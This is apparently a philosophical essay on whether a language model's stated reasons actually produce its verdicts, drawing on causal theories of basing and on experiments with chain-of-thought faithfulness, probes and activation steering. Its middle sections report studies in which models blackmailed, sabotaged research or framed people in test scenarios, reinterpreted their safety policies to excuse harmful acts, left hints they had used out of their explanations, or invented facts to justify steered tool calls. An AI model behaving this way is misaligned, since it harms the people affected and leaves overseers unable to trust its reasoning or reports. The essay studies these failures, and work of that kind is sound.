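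Fischer and Ravizza could reply that Roland fails the test of receptivity because he does not recognise the reasons himself, unless we count Daniele's thinking as part of Roland's mechanism. One might also say that trusting a good adviser is a respectable reason. Still, if Roland told his partner that he had weighed his feelings and found them decisive, he would be giving someone else's reason as his own.

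Heering also argues that acting for a reason takes more than being caused to act by it. In one example, David and Adina belong to a cult whose god decrees that anyone who loves someone other than their partner must leave that partner. Both love someone else and leave because of it. Adina also sees that staying would be unfair to her partner, while David sees only the decree. The same fact causes both decisions, but Heering holds that only Adina leaves for the reason that this fact provides. If he is right, a person can correctly cite a fact as the cause of her decision and still be wrong to call it her reason, because she does not grasp why it counts in favor of the decision.

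Heering's own proposal, in his thesis *Actual Control* (2020), is that an action is a response to a reason if and only if the reason rationally explains the action and the explanation cannot be split into independent parts. If the colleague is sincere, the patient's request explains both why she ought to keep quiet and why she says no. If she is frightened, the request explains why she ought to keep quiet, but her fear explains why she says no. She would then have reached the right answer by luck, even if she would have followed the request on most other days. Unlike moderate responsiveness, this account depends on what explains the verdict she actually gave.

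But it may not be entirely luck. The hospital probably made its rule because patients' wishes for privacy matter. If so, the importance of privacy explains why she ought to keep quiet and also, through the rule and her fear of it, why she says no. Yet she is still rationalizing when she cites the request. Heering can answer that the request must rationally explain her refusal by being her reason for it, and that a history leading from one to the other is not enough. But then the account depends mostly on what it is for something to be her reason, which is what the theories of basing tried to define.

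## Whether a verdict fixed by training can still rest on reasons

The frightened colleague's verdict traces back partly to patients' wishes, because the hospital wrote its rule to protect them. A language model's verdict has a similar history. People who wrote about medical confidentiality had reasons for their views, and training turned what they wrote into parameters. When the nurse asks her question, the model answers, "No, because the patient asked us to keep it private." Its parameters do not change while it answers, but this rules out the patient's request as the reason for its verdict only if training fixed a single answer in advance, rather than a rule for getting from cases to answers.

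### A fixed answer and a fixed rule

Suppose developers rewarded a model for answering no every time someone asked whether to tell a relative. The nurse describes a patient who asked for privacy, and the model answers no. She describes another who begged the staff to call his daughter, and it answers no again. If the model cites the first patient's request for privacy as its reason, it fails all three criteria, because the request did not produce the verdict, removing it would change nothing, and the model's answers do not respond to any other moral reason either.

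Another model learned from more varied examples. It answers no if the patient asked for privacy and yes if he asked the staff to tell his daughter, and it takes account of any danger to her own health. Its parameters are just as fixed, but it passes the counterfactual test because its answer depends on what the patient wanted. Fixed parameters don't prevent it from meeting the other two criteria.

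Giving the same answer every time matters little to whether a model's verdict rests on reasons. Developers can set a model to choose the most probable next word, which makes its output predictable, or let it choose more randomly. Fischer argues that our view of ourselves as responsible agents should not depend on whether the laws of nature have probabilities of 99% or 100%. Similarly, a model's answer may depend on the request to the same degree whether it says no 99 times out of 100 or every time.

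Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, proposes two measures that help make this more exact. A model takes a text *x* and assigns a probability to each possible next word. If *t* is a change to the text that preserves its logic, such as a rewording, the model's two sets of probabilities should be nearly the same:

V(κ(·|x), κ(·|t(x))) ≤ ε

Here κ(·|x) stands for the model's probabilities after *x*, and V is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of words. Under the other measure, if a rule of inference leads from *x* to *y*, the model should give *y* a probability of at least 1 − δ after reading *x*. The smaller ε and δ are, the more stable and logical the model's output is.

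A model that always answers "no" gets a perfect ε, since rewording the question never changes its answer. It also gets an excellent δ for the rule that one should keep quiet when a patient asks for privacy. It does badly only on a rule that leads to "yes". So the nurse has to try cases where the answer should change as well as cases where it should stay the same.

Højer concludes that language models do not reason, because training makes them match patterns in a body of text and does not enforce logical consistency. This is a good reason not to assume that a model will be consistent. But a colleague who answers written questions also gives answers with certain probabilities after reading certain texts. Since the description fits both her and the model, we can't use it to determine whether either of them refuses because of the request.

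When we use the counterfactual test to check a reason a model cites, we should keep its training fixed and vary the prompt. Almost any verdict would change under different training, since developers could have rewarded "yes". The colleague might also have said yes if she had grown up among people who believed that families have a right to know, but this doesn't show that her "no" rests on her upbringing instead of the request.

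Varying the training instead shows why the model follows this rule and not another. Several rules may give the same verdict on every case in the training data, just as the hospital rule and the patients' wishes could lead to the same decisions on the ward for years.

### The cause in training and the cause of the answer

On the history version of the causal theory, a verdict rests on whatever helped to produce it. Training gave the model a general disposition, but the model had no verdict about this patient until the nurse typed her question. Her request may have helped to produce the verdict, in which case the verdict rests on the request as well as on training.

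With people, we distinguish the cause of a habit from the reason for acting on it. A colleague may respect patients' privacy because her mother praised her for keeping secrets. The praise explains why she has the habit, but it is not her reason for keeping this patient's secret. In the same way, approval from raters can explain why a model gives weight to requests for privacy without being the reason for its answer.

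A model might instead have learned to recognise the kind of question for which raters prefer a cautious answer. It might say no whenever the word "confidential" appears, and still cite the request as its reason. This model is much like the frightened colleague. It may have received the same rewards as the other model, but a different part of the prompt affects its answer.

The sustaining version of the theory is hard to apply to a model's general disposition. The colleague may have started keeping secrets for the praise and later come to see why privacy matters, and that insight may now sustain her conviction. A model's parameters simply stay the same between conversations. Within a conversation, however, a verdict can persist after the reason for it is gone. If the nurse mentions, after the model's first "no", that the patient has withdrawn his request, the model may repeat "no" partly because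 it has already given that answer. The request would have produced the verdict, and the earlier answer would now help sustain it. The nurse can check for this by giving the model all the current facts in a new conversation.

### Whether a model can base an answer on anything

Gottlieb and colleagues doubt that a fact in the prompt can be a model's reason at all, which we have assumed so far. They propose a test for whether a transition between two thoughts is an inference or an association. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, may still feel sick at the smell after learning that the fish had been poisoned. Arguments do not remove this association. It fades only through extinction, in which she repeatedly smells the dish without getting sick, or counterconditioning, in which the smell comes to be paired with something good. A transition is probably associative if these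 are the only ways to change it directly.

They then consider how people change a model's behavior. In their example, a model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" continues "sleep" with "furiously" until it is trained further on text in which other words follow "sleep". They regard this as extinction, and training on human ratings as counterconditioning, because low scores discourage an output. Adjusting a setting such as randomness does not target any particular transition between words.

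Conversation looks like an exception, since the nurse can give the model a reason and watch its answer change. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a consideration can be someone's motivating reason only if that person believes it. They argue that a model's beliefs, if it has any, would be stored in its parameters, which do not change during a conversation. So nothing the nurse types can become one of the model's beliefs, or therefore one of its reasons.

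This reply seems to ask too much of a belief. A colleague who can no longer form lasting memories could still hear the patient's request and, a minute later, refuse to tell the daughter because of it. Gottlieb and colleagues count momentary judgments as thoughts, alongside standing beliefs. In a model, the counterpart of such a judgment would be the temporary activations that the prompt produces. Whether these work enough like a judgment is partly an empirical question, and the fact that the parameters stay the same doesn't answer it. Gottlieb and colleagues also grant that models seem to learn from examples within a prompt, and that this doesn't look much like association.

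Even if models only associate, some could be far more sensitive to what the patient wants than the colleague, who would have rejected any proposal once the request had upset her. For example, a model's associations might lead to "no" when he wants privacy and to "yes" when he wants his daughter to know.

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, reaches a similar conclusion from experiments in which a language model worked on two engineering tasks. In one, it tried to make code run faster by choosing among 12 instructions to a compiler, the program that translates code into a form a computer can execute. In the other, it adjusted 24 settings that control how a neural network trains. In each round, the model stated a hypothesis and chose an action. Chacón Sartori counted how often the action improved the result and how often the measurements changed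 as the hypothesis predicted.

| Task | Actions that improved the result | Hypotheses that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | 72% | 41% |
| Neural network | 60% | 90% |

For one program, the model recommended a change that was supposed to reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses hardly changed. In the neural network task, the model correctly identified why training had become unstable, but its fix raised the network's error from 0.77 to 1.17.

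Chacón Sartori argues that the basing relation is missing in both tasks. On the compiler task, actions succeeded despite wrong explanations, and on the network task, correct explanations did not lead to successful actions. Real understanding would require correct actions that happen because of correct explanations.

The experiments don't show that the actions failed to rest on the explanations. The colleague who mixed up two patients said no because of a request that this patient never made, but she was still reasoning. The model may likewise have chosen its compiler instruction because it expected fewer cache misses. Its success would then be lucky, but its choice would still rest on its explanation. Similarly, a doctor can prescribe a drug because of a correct diagnosis, and the drug can still fail. Chacón Sartori objects that a good doctor knows when she can't treat a disease, whereas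 the model recommends remedies with the same confidence either way. That is a serious fault, but it concerns how well the model judges its own abilities. To show that an action doesn't rest on its explanation, one would have to change the explanation and find that the action stays the same.

The paper's treatment of skilled craftsmen raises another difficulty. Chacón Sartori holds that a craftsman who can't explain her skill still has basing, because her actions come from her experience. But the paper proposes that the compiler successes came from good rules of thumb the model picked up in training. By that standard, the model would also have basing, but with a wrong account of it. It would then be rationalizing much as the experienced nurse does if she cites the request when her verdict rests on a reliable feeling.

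Chacón Sartori cautions that the numbers could be off by 10 to 15 percentage points, and claims only that a model's advice can work even when its explanation is wrong. A fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence that a model knows why its advice works. Moral verdicts are harder to check than compilers, since no instrument measures whether the "no" was right.

### Manipulation, design and upbringing

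Reasons-responsiveness seems easier for a model to satisfy. We can treat the trained network as the mechanism and test how it responds to different facts. But the model may seem to fail Fischer's further condition, that the mechanism be the agent's own, because its developers deliberately shaped its dispositions.

Derk Pereboom's manipulation argument is the best-known attempt to show that such histories undermine responsibility. Professor Plum kills Ms. White for his own advantage. In Case 1, neuroscientists manipulate his brain so that he reasons selfishly. In Case 2, they design him at the beginning of his life to reason that way. In Case 3, strict training at home and in his community has the same effect. In Case 4, Plum is an ordinary person in a world where earlier causes determine everything. In all four cases, he meets the usual conditions for responsibility, including responsiveness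 to reasons. Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible in Case 1, and that no difference between one case and the next is large enough to make him responsible in Case 4.

In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom discusses Fischer's reply, which distinguishes Case 1 from Case 2. Fischer argues that direct manipulation violates the ownership condition, so Plum is not responsible in Case 1. Design at the start of life, as in Case 2, need not violate it, even if the designers intended the outcome. Pereboom grants that he had neglected this condition and concentrated on responsiveness.

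Training resembles Case 2, because it is over before the conversation begins. Steering, in which someone adds a chosen direction to the model's activations while it answers, is closer to Case 1. On Fischer's view, a history of design would not by itself prevent a trained model from owning its mechanism. The model would also need to see itself as an agent, and the evidence on this is unclear. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, on documents about the character they want it to have. The trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. Kutasov and colleagues infer that the models do not fully identify with Claude. But these answers might not reveal what, if anything, a model believes about its own agency.

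The dispute about ownership seems less important for telling reasoning from rationalization than it first appears. If Plum says in Case 1 that he killed White for his own advantage, he is telling the truth, because he acted on that motive even though the neuroscientists gave it to him. Their manipulation may excuse him, but it does not make him a rationalizer. A model would be rationalizing if an intervention produced its verdict directly and left it to supply reasons. For example, if someone steered a model toward "no" regardless of the facts, and it then cited the patient's request, the citation would be a rationalization no matter who owned the mechanism.

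Case 3 is close to ordinary upbringing. Parents reward verdicts long before a child can judge them, and they also teach her what reasons to give. Yet we believe an adult can keep a promise because she promised, even if she learned to keep promises by being scolded. In this respect, the comparison supports the view that a trained model's verdict can rest on reasons.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. A colleague who meets a patient harmed by secrecy can change her mind permanently. A model can take the nurse's objection into account for the rest of the conversation, but the next nurse will get the same model as before unless developers train it further. The colleague also sees what happens to patients when someone betrays their trust, while a model trained on text has mostly learned about it from written accounts.

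Agreement is also weaker evidence when it comes from a model. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behavior Anthropic intends for Claude, explains most of its rules because Anthropic wants Claude to understand the reasoning and "ideally agree" with it. But Anthropic also uses the constitution to produce training data, so if Claude says it agrees, the training may have produced that statement along with the behavior. A child's agreement with her parents has the same weakness while she knows only her family's views, and it becomes more convincing after she has heard others. A model has read many opposing views in pretraining, but later training can reward agreement directly, and more precisely than parents can.

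### Training on reasons and training on verdicts alone

Anthropic expects that adding explanations to a model's training will change what the model does in new situations. If explanations only taught the model what to say, they should make little difference there. According to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a few well-understood rules combined with good judgment tend to generalise better than unexplained constraints. For example, if Claude learned always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this didn't help the person, it might come to treat protecting itself as more important than meeting people's needs.

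Kutasov and colleagues placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to advance its goals, and it did so in 22% of cases. They then trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. This reasoning was part of the visible answer, not a hidden chain of thought.

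A much smaller set of examples worked as well, although in these the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%.

These results show that training on reasons changes more than the wording of a model's answers, but not that the model acts for those reasons. The right response in every test situation is to resist, so a model that had learned a fixed refusal would get a perfect score. Some other evidence suggests that Anthropic's newer methods taught more than a narrow refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on situations like the test, hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the newer methods. The examples with reasoning may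 also have taught the model to imitate a more conscientious character. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why their methods work.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, provide clearer evidence that reasons can determine which rule a model learns. They trained two copies of a small model on documents explaining a preference for certain cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained the preference by the value of affordability, and the other's by American values. Both copies then received identical training on the cheese preferences alone. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents had less effect without the cheese training.

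The two models had learned the same verdicts about cheese, so nobody could have told from those verdicts which value each model would extend to other subjects. The researchers had trained the models on documents with different values, and varied test questions revealed that the models followed different rules. This result makes it plausible that each model's later preferences depended on the value in its documents. It leaves open whether a model cites affordability because it understands why affordability matters or because it has learned to favor cheap things and describe them as affordable.

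The same method reduced harmful choices in situations like those in the tests on Claude. The rate for Qwen2.5-32B fell from 68% to 5%. Li and colleagues also tested a method based on deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about its developer's written principles before it answers, and it reduced the rate to 48%. The first method's advantage was smaller for Qwen3-32B (7% against 14%), and it disappeared when the researchers used much more data.

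Li and colleagues also varied the written principles themselves. One version contained only rules, another added explanations of the values behind them, and a third, about as long as the second, added more detailed rules instead. Some models that had learned only the bare rules reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify harmful actions, much as Dana reinterpreted the newspaper seller's mistake to justify keeping his money. Qwen2.5 did this at a rate of 20% under the bare rules, 12% with the more detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. Explaining the rules seems to make this kind of excuse rarer. But Li and colleagues identified the excuses from the reasoning the models wrote, so a lower rate shows only that the models wrote fewer of them, not that the written reasoning decided what they did.

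## Testing a language model: does the chain of thought produce the verdict?

Nobody can tell just by reading a chain of thought whether it led the model to its verdict, so researchers change something and see whether the verdict changes too. They can vary when the model writes its reasons, edit the reasons, or alter the activations from which the model produces both the reasons and the verdict.

These experiments test only the link between the written reasoning and the verdict, not whether the verdict depends on the facts in the nurse's question.

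### Reasons written before and after the decision

The simplest procedure is to vary whether the model gives its reasons before or after it chooses. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave language models 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two people or groups to save. The people differed in age, gender, fitness and social status, and the groups had one to five members. The researchers told the models either to think step by step and then choose, or to choose first and then explain.

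Another model sorted the reasons into 16 kinds. Eight were consequentialist, appealing to outcomes such as saving more lives or saving people who will contribute more in future. The other eight were deontological, appealing to duties, rights or fairness, for example by treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. On average, consequentialist reasons made up about 53% of the total when the models reasoned first and 62% when they decided first. Samway and colleagues report these results as the consequentialist share minus the deontological share, which was 0.052 and 0.230 respectively.

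Samway and colleagues suggest that a model that has to decide first may rely on associations it picked up in training and then construct a consequentialist justification. But the models also made different decisions in the two orders, so their reasons may have changed simply because they had different verdicts to justify. When the groups differed in size, the models saved the larger one about 79% of the time if they reasoned first and about 64% of the time if they decided first.

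Oddly, the models appealed to outcomes more often in the order in which they saved fewer people. This can happen because the consequentialist reasons include life expectancy and what people will contribute, so a model can save one doctor instead of five criminals and still cite outcomes. Testing whether the order itself affects the reasons would require comparing only the dilemmas on which a model gave the same verdict in both orders.

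The difference in verdicts seems the more useful finding. The dilemmas were the same, so asking for the reasoning first changed some of the choices. But this doesn't show that the models chose for the reasons they wrote. Samway and colleagues also didn't compare moral reasoning with a non-moral writing task of the same length, as the experiments on Llama-3.1 and OLMo-3 did.

They also found that the kinds of reason a model cited correlated more closely with how often it saved the larger group when it reasoned before deciding than when it explained its decision afterwards. They take this as a sign that reasoning beforehand is more faithful, but grant that they can't establish causality. A general preference for saving more lives could lead a model both to cite the number of lives and to save the larger group, even if the written reasons had no effect on its choice.

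Of the three criteria, this procedure comes closest to testing the basing relation, as defined in the history version of the causal theory, because it varies whether the written reasons come early enough to help produce the verdict.

### Hints that the model does not mention

Researchers can also add something to a question that might sway the model, then see whether the model mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that features of a prompt could push models toward a particular answer without appearing in their explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues put hints into test questions for reasoning models, which are trained to deliberate in writing before they answer, and counted how often the models mentioned a hint they had used. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, give the rate as less than 20%, while Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, gives it as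 25% to 39%. By either figure, the models usually didn't mention the hint. The rates may be different for the several generations of models released since then.

This procedure tests whether the answer would change if something the model does not cite were different. The nurse could try it by adding to her question that the head of the ward would prefer the daughter not to know. If the answer changes from yes to no and the model cites only the patient's request, it has left out at least part of the explanation.

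The request may still have had an effect. The model may be like the colleague who refuses a daughter in tears partly out of respect for the patient and partly out of fear. Conversely, a model that mentions the head of the ward may still list other reasons that made no difference to its verdict.

### Altering one step of the reasoning

A more direct approach is to alter the reasoning and leave the question alone. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, measure how much a model's answer depends on each step it has written. The model reads a question *q*, writes reasoning *r* and gives an answer *a*. The researchers then replace one step, which gives them altered reasoning *r′*, and calculate:

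log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r′)

Here p(a | q, r) is the probability the model assigns to its original answer given the question and its original reasoning, and p(a | q, r′) is the probability it assigns to the same answer given the question and the altered reasoning. A score of *s* means the alteration made the original answer *e*ˢ times less likely. Suppose the model gives "no" a probability of 0.90 after its own reasoning about the patient's request. If replacing a step lowers the probability to 0.45, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. If the probability falls only to 0.88, the score is about 0.02.

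Swaroop and colleagues replaced each step in turn with an irrelevant fact from a similar subject, reworded to match the model's style. They let the model rewrite the rest of its reasoning each time, then averaged the scores. For three small models, the averages were between 0.47 and 1.16 on school arithmetic, so a typical alteration made the original answer 1.6 to 3.2 times less likely. On yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, the averages were only 0.03 to 0.09, so the alterations made hardly any difference.

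The models seem to have depended on written reasoning when they needed it to answer correctly. Mistral-7B solved 50% of the harder arithmetic problems when it reasoned in writing and 8% when it did not. On the yes-or-no questions, it was right 77% of the time with written reasoning and 72% without. Swaroop and colleagues did not test moral questions, but a question like the nurse's is also a yes-or-no question, and a model may well have an answer before it writes any reasoning.

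A low score can mislead because the question still contains the facts. If someone deletes the step about the patient's request, the model can still find the request in the nurse's question. The score may also be low because the remaining steps are enough to support the answer. And if someone alters a step so that it makes no sense, the model may correct it as it continues.

Swaroop and colleagues also tried keeping the later steps unchanged after altering one, and removing the altered step together with everything after it. For Mistral-7B on the harder arithmetic problems, the average score was 1.16 when the model rewrote the later steps, 1.10 when the researchers kept them, and 3.95 when they removed the altered step and all later ones. The large effect of removal suggests the model needed its reasoning as a whole much more than it needed any one step.

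High scores can also mislead. A confusing passage can make any answer less likely, and Swaroop and colleagues discarded examples with scores above 8 from their training data because the text was typically incoherent. The score measures a change in confidence, which may leave the verdict the same. If the probability of "no" falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the score is 0.50, but "no" is still the most likely answer.

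Swaroop and colleagues used the scores to train models to depend more on what they write, which raised Mistral-7B's average on the yes-or-no questions from 0.07 to 0.72. Such training brings the written steps closer to causing the answer, as a causal theory of the basing relation requires, but it doesn't necessarily make the model more responsive to reasons. A colleague who drops a sound verdict because someone slipped an irrelevant sentence into her notes depends on her notes, but she isn't reasoning well.

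### Giving the model someone else's reasoning

An experiment in *MOREBENCH* (2025) replaced the whole chain of thought on 30 moral dilemmas, each with two possible actions. Experts in moral philosophy had written arguments of about 500 words for each action. The researchers first recorded which action a model chose after its own reasoning. They then replaced that reasoning with an expert's argument for the same action and recorded the choice again, and did the same with an expert's argument for the other action. The table gives the percentage of choices that changed, averaged over five trials.

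| Model | Changed after an agreeing argument | Changed after an opposing argument |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 2.0% | 80.7% |
| GPT-5-mini-high | 1.3% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 9.6% | 92.3% |

The paper's description of the experiment includes Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, but its results list GPT-5-mini-high instead. The paper also describes all three models as open-weight, which fits Qwen but not GPT-5-mini.

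The researchers conclude that the chain of thought is probably faithful on these dilemmas. The agreeing arguments are a good control because they show that unfamiliar text alone rarely changes a choice. The experiment therefore shows that the models' choices depend on which action the text in the chain of thought's position supports.

It is less clear whether the models' own reasoning produced their original choices. Suppose someone imitates the colleague's handwriting and adds a page to her notes that argues well for telling the daughter, and the colleague changes her mind after reading it. This shows that a good argument can persuade her, but not whether her earlier notes produced her first verdict, because she might have written them after she had already decided.

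Other experiments show that misleading reasoning can change a model's answer even when the model didn't need reasoning to reach it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* tested 50 correct answers for each combination of five models and four tasks, replacing the model's reasoning with either an ellipsis or reasoning that contained a mistake pointing to the opposite answer. The ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations. But on a task about spotting anachronisms, the misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers for every model. None of the three conditions in *MOREBENCH* used an empty chain of thought, so we can't tell whether its models needed their reasoning.

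Swapping the reasoning could reveal more about a model's responsiveness to reasons if the arguments varied in quality. A model that is receptive to the difference would change its verdict for a strong argument but not for a weak one, while a model that follows both equally is just deferring to whatever is in its chain of thought. The experts had also written low- and medium-quality arguments for the same 30 dilemmas, which would have suited this test.

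As further evidence, *MOREBENCH* scored each model's chain of thought and final response by how well they met criteria that experts had written for good moral reasoning. The scores had a correlation of 0.472, which *MOREBENCH* interprets as moderate faithfulness. But both scores measure the quality of a text, and neither depends on which action the model chose or why. A model that tends to mention the relevant considerations will probably mention them in both places, even if it writes the response without using the chain of thought. Similarly, a colleague who writes careful notes and gives careful explanations may have made her decision out of fear. A low correlation would not show unfaithfulness either, since a model could reason well and then give a short answer that omits most of the considerations.

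### Easy and hard questions

Jia and Mu show that whether a model's written reasoning matters may depend on how hard the question is for that model. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly in several steps, altered one step, cut off everything after it, and had the model continue from there. The altered step might contain a 7 instead of a 2, or a confident statement of a wrong answer. They counted how often the model followed the altered step to a wrong answer.

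| Questions | Normally answered correctly | Followed the altered step |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Knowledge in many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The comparison between the three sets is not quite fair, because Jia and Mu changed numbers in the arithmetic and wording elsewhere. They also tried the verbal alterations on the arithmetic questions, and the model followed them 6.5% of the time. When they tried numerical alterations on hard multistep arithmetic, it followed them 64.5% of the time. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that their statistical analysis explained, and the kind of alteration for 0.8%. The effect of difficulty also appeared within the knowledge questions, which all had the same format. The model followed 7.5% of the alterations in high-school psychology and 53.7% in a subject called global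 facts.

The pattern recurred in Llama-3.1-8B. It was weaker in a version of Qwen-7B trained for reasoning, which followed altered steps less often in general. Jia and Mu also tried to separate cases in which a model silently ignored the altered step from cases in which it corrected the step, but this distinction depended heavily on the instructions they gave the model that sorted the answers. Their main result does not depend on this distinction. Two people who independently checked 500 continuations agreed in every case about whether the model had followed the altered step.

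The procedure tests whether the answer depends on a written step. On easy questions it usually doesn't, probably because the model can reach the answer without the text. The answer is then overdetermined, like the verdict of a colleague who respects both the request and the rule. On hard questions, the model follows the text more often, but the test again can't separate reliance on its own reasoning from willingness to follow a mistake someone else inserted.

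This result is hard to apply to moral questions because Jia and Mu measure difficulty by how often the model gives the right answer, and moral dilemmas often have no agreed answer. We could instead ask a model the same question many times without letting it reason, and see how often it gives the same verdict. The nurse's question is probably easy by this measure when the patient has clearly asked for privacy, so the chain of thought may have little effect on the verdict. The dilemmas in *MOREBENCH* are probably hard, because the researchers wanted cases with more than one defensible answer. If so, the figures of 80% to 92% may not apply to moral questions that are nearly settled.

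### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

A model processes the whole question before it writes a word, producing long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer of the network. If researchers can read the model's answer from these activations, the model was at least leaning toward that answer before it wrote its reasoning.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* uses a simple probe to predict a model's answer from its activations just before it starts reasoning. To build the probe, the researchers recorded these activations for 500 questions with two possible answers, such as yes and no. They averaged the activations for the questions the model went on to answer yes, did the same for no, and subtracted the no average from the yes average. The difference is a direction in activation space. For a new question, the probe measures how closely the activations point in that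 direction, and a higher value predicts yes.

They reported the probe's accuracy as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen question that the model answers yes gets a higher value than a randomly chosen question that it answers no. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. One of their four tasks, using the Social Chemistry dataset, was to decide whether someone's conduct in a social situation is acceptable. This is close to a moral verdict, though such situations can be matters of manners. On this task, the AUC was between 0.993 and 0.998 in all five models. Written reasoning also hardly changed how often the models were right. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, was right 87.0% of the time without it and 86.4% with it.

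On logical deduction the AUC was much lower, between 0.69 and 0.88, and written reasoning helped more, raising the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65.4% to 89.6%. This difference between the tasks makes the probe results more credible, since the answer was harder to predict in advance when the models had more left to work out.

Before a model writes anything, its activations depend only on the prompt. A probe that predicts the answer from those activations will therefore make the same prediction every time a question is asked, even if the model sometimes answers yes and sometimes no. The probe can be nearly perfect only if the question nearly settles the answer. Its accuracy doesn't show which facts in the question settle the answer, or whether the model will cite them.

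The probe may also be detecting the facts of the case instead of a decision about it. If most of the unacceptable conduct in the Social Chemistry questions is unkind, a direction that represents unkindness will predict the answers well. The researchers think their probes pick up general concepts, such as implausibility, that determine the answer in context. On the ward, a probe might pick up the model's representation of the patient's request for privacy, which would be enough to predict the "no".

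Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for early decisions in reasoning models. They studied a practical choice, whether to call an external tool such as a search function or answer without one. They trained probes to predict this choice in two models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, using two sets of test questions. Before the models had written any reasoning, the probes' AUC was above 0.90 for all four combinations of model and question set, and above 0.95 for three. It fell early in the reasoning, then rose close to 1 by the end.

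The decision a probe detected at the start of the reasoning matched the one it detected at the end more than 80% of the time. The models therefore usually kept their first leaning, but they may have revised it in up to a fifth of cases. For those cases, at least, it would be wrong to say the model had already decided.

In a small experiment that raises the same question, Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away to wash a car. The correct answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, to examine some runs just before the answer appeared. The oracle answered "walk" for 10 of 16 runs that ended in "walk" and for 5 of 6 that ended in "drive". On activations from unrelated prompts, it answered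 "walk" only 17% of the time.

Jo suggests that walking was the model's default and that longer reasoning occasionally overrode it late. This fits with nine of the ten correct answers coming when the model deliberated at length. But if the reasoning had already overridden the default, we would expect the activations just before the word "drive" to show it. The oracle may have picked up the model's general association with short trips and missed the decision. The oracle was also very sensitive to wording. When Jo included the answer in the activations as a check, the oracle identified "walk" in 11 of 16 runs when the question named both options, but in only 2 of 16 when the question about what the model would answer was open-ended.

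### Steering the decision

Activations that predict an answer may not influence it. To test whether they do, researchers steer the model along or against the probe's direction and see whether the answer changes. If the direction has no causal role, steering along it should affect the answer no more than steering equally strongly in some other direction.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* compared steering along the probe's direction with steering along random directions of the same size at right angles to it, in all five models. The probe's direction was always more effective. The random directions also had some effect, especially in the smaller models, probably because a large enough disturbance makes a model guess. With only two possible answers, guessing would change about half of them. For one reasoning model, the paper reports some success in reading the answer early but little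 in changing it by steering.

Esakkiraja and colleagues had more success with reasoning models. For each combination, they used 100 new examples in which the model had called a tool and pushed it not to, and 100 in which it had not called one and pushed it to do so. They report that the share of decisions that changed ranged from 7% to 79% overall. The table shows the rates at the strongest setting, with written reasoning.

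| Model and test questions | Changed to calling a tool | Changed to not calling one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53% | 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79% | 58% |

As a control, steering with a direction of similar size from an unrelated task about true and false statements changed none of the decisions, so the effect was specific to the direction for calling a tool. In many cases, though, steering with the tool-calling direction did not change the decision either, and in some of these the models reasoned for much longer than before.

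Steering changed more of Qwen3-4B's decisions when the model reasoned in writing than when it didn't. On When2Call, 62% of the decisions changed to calling a tool with written reasoning and 29% without it. We might have expected written reasoning to help the model notice that a decision it was steered toward made no sense. Steering possibly had more effect because the researchers kept adding the direction while the model wrote, so a longer text gave it more opportunities to influence the decision.

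The reasoning that accompanied the changed decisions was often poor. In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", and the only tool available sets the volume. Without steering, the model explains that it can't play songs. With steering, it considers the same mismatch, concludes that setting the volume to 100 is the correct action, and does so. Two other language models sorted the reasoning in each example into six kinds. They agreed on 58 of the 62 cases in which steering led Qwen3-4B to call a tool on When2Call. In 53 of these, they found that Qwen3-4B invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call. In the other five, they found that it acknowledged a problem and then dismissed it for a weak reason.

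This is probably rationalization in some cases, where the direction pushed the model toward an action it had no good reason to take and it wrote down a bad reason. But steering may instead have led the model to write a false premise, and that premise may have led it to the action. The stated reason would then be part of the cause, and the model would be more like Schwitzgebel's revolutionary, whom a bad argument really convinces, than like the frightened colleague.

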